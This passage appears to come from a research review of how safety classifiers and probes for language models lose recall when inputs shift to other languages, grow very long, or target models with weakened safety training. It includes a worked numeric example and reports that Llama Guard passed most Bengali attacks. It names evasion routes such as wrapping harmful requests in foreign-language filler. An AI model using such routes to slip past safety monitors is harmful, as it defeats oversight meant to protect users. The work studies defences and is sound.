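Two shifts can together reduce recall by more than the sum of their separate effects, even if their effects on the detector's score add up. In an invented example, the scores of unsafe inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The new language lowers them by 0.6 and the added length lowers them by 1.0.

| Condition | Average unsafe score minus threshold | Recall |
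|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1.28 | 90% |
| Other language, short | 0.68 | 75% |
| English, long | 0.28 | 61% |
| Other language, long | −0.32 | 37% |

Separately, the two shifts lower recall by 15 and 29 points, which would leave it at 46% if the losses added up. Together they leave it at 37%, because the second shift moves scores that the first has already brought close to the threshold. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum if one shift brings recall near zero and leaves little for the other to remove. Researchers therefore need to report scores as well as recall to show whether two shifts really interact. Measuring an interaction means comparing four conditions instead of two, which takes at least twice as many prompts per condition to detect an effect of the same size.

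None of the studies above combines all three conditions (another language, a very long input and weakened safety training), and the evidence on pairs of them is indirect. Chen and colleagues surrounded the harmful request with Chinese filler but didn't change the language of the request itself, so their test doesn't show what happens to a Thai request in a long Thai document.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the effects of unfamiliar data and missing safety training together. They trained probes on base models and on the assistant versions of the same models, then tested both sets on a new harmful dataset. The probes detected 33% of the new data on the base version of Gemma and 34% on the assistant version, 47% and 42% on Llama, and 46% and 43% on Qwen. The probes did not perform consistently worse on the models without safety training. However, each probe was trained on the same model it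 was tested on, so the result doesn't apply to a frozen probe on a model that later stops refusing harmful requests.

Weakening a model doesn't change the recall of a guard that reads only prompts, so the main danger of combining a new language with a weakened model is that more attacks succeed against the system as a whole. In *SoK*, Llama Guard let through 95.2% of the Bengali attacks, but few succeeded because Llama 3 seldom gave a harmful answer. If a weakened version gave harmful answers to 90% of the prompts that got through, about 86% of all the Bengali attacks would succeed.
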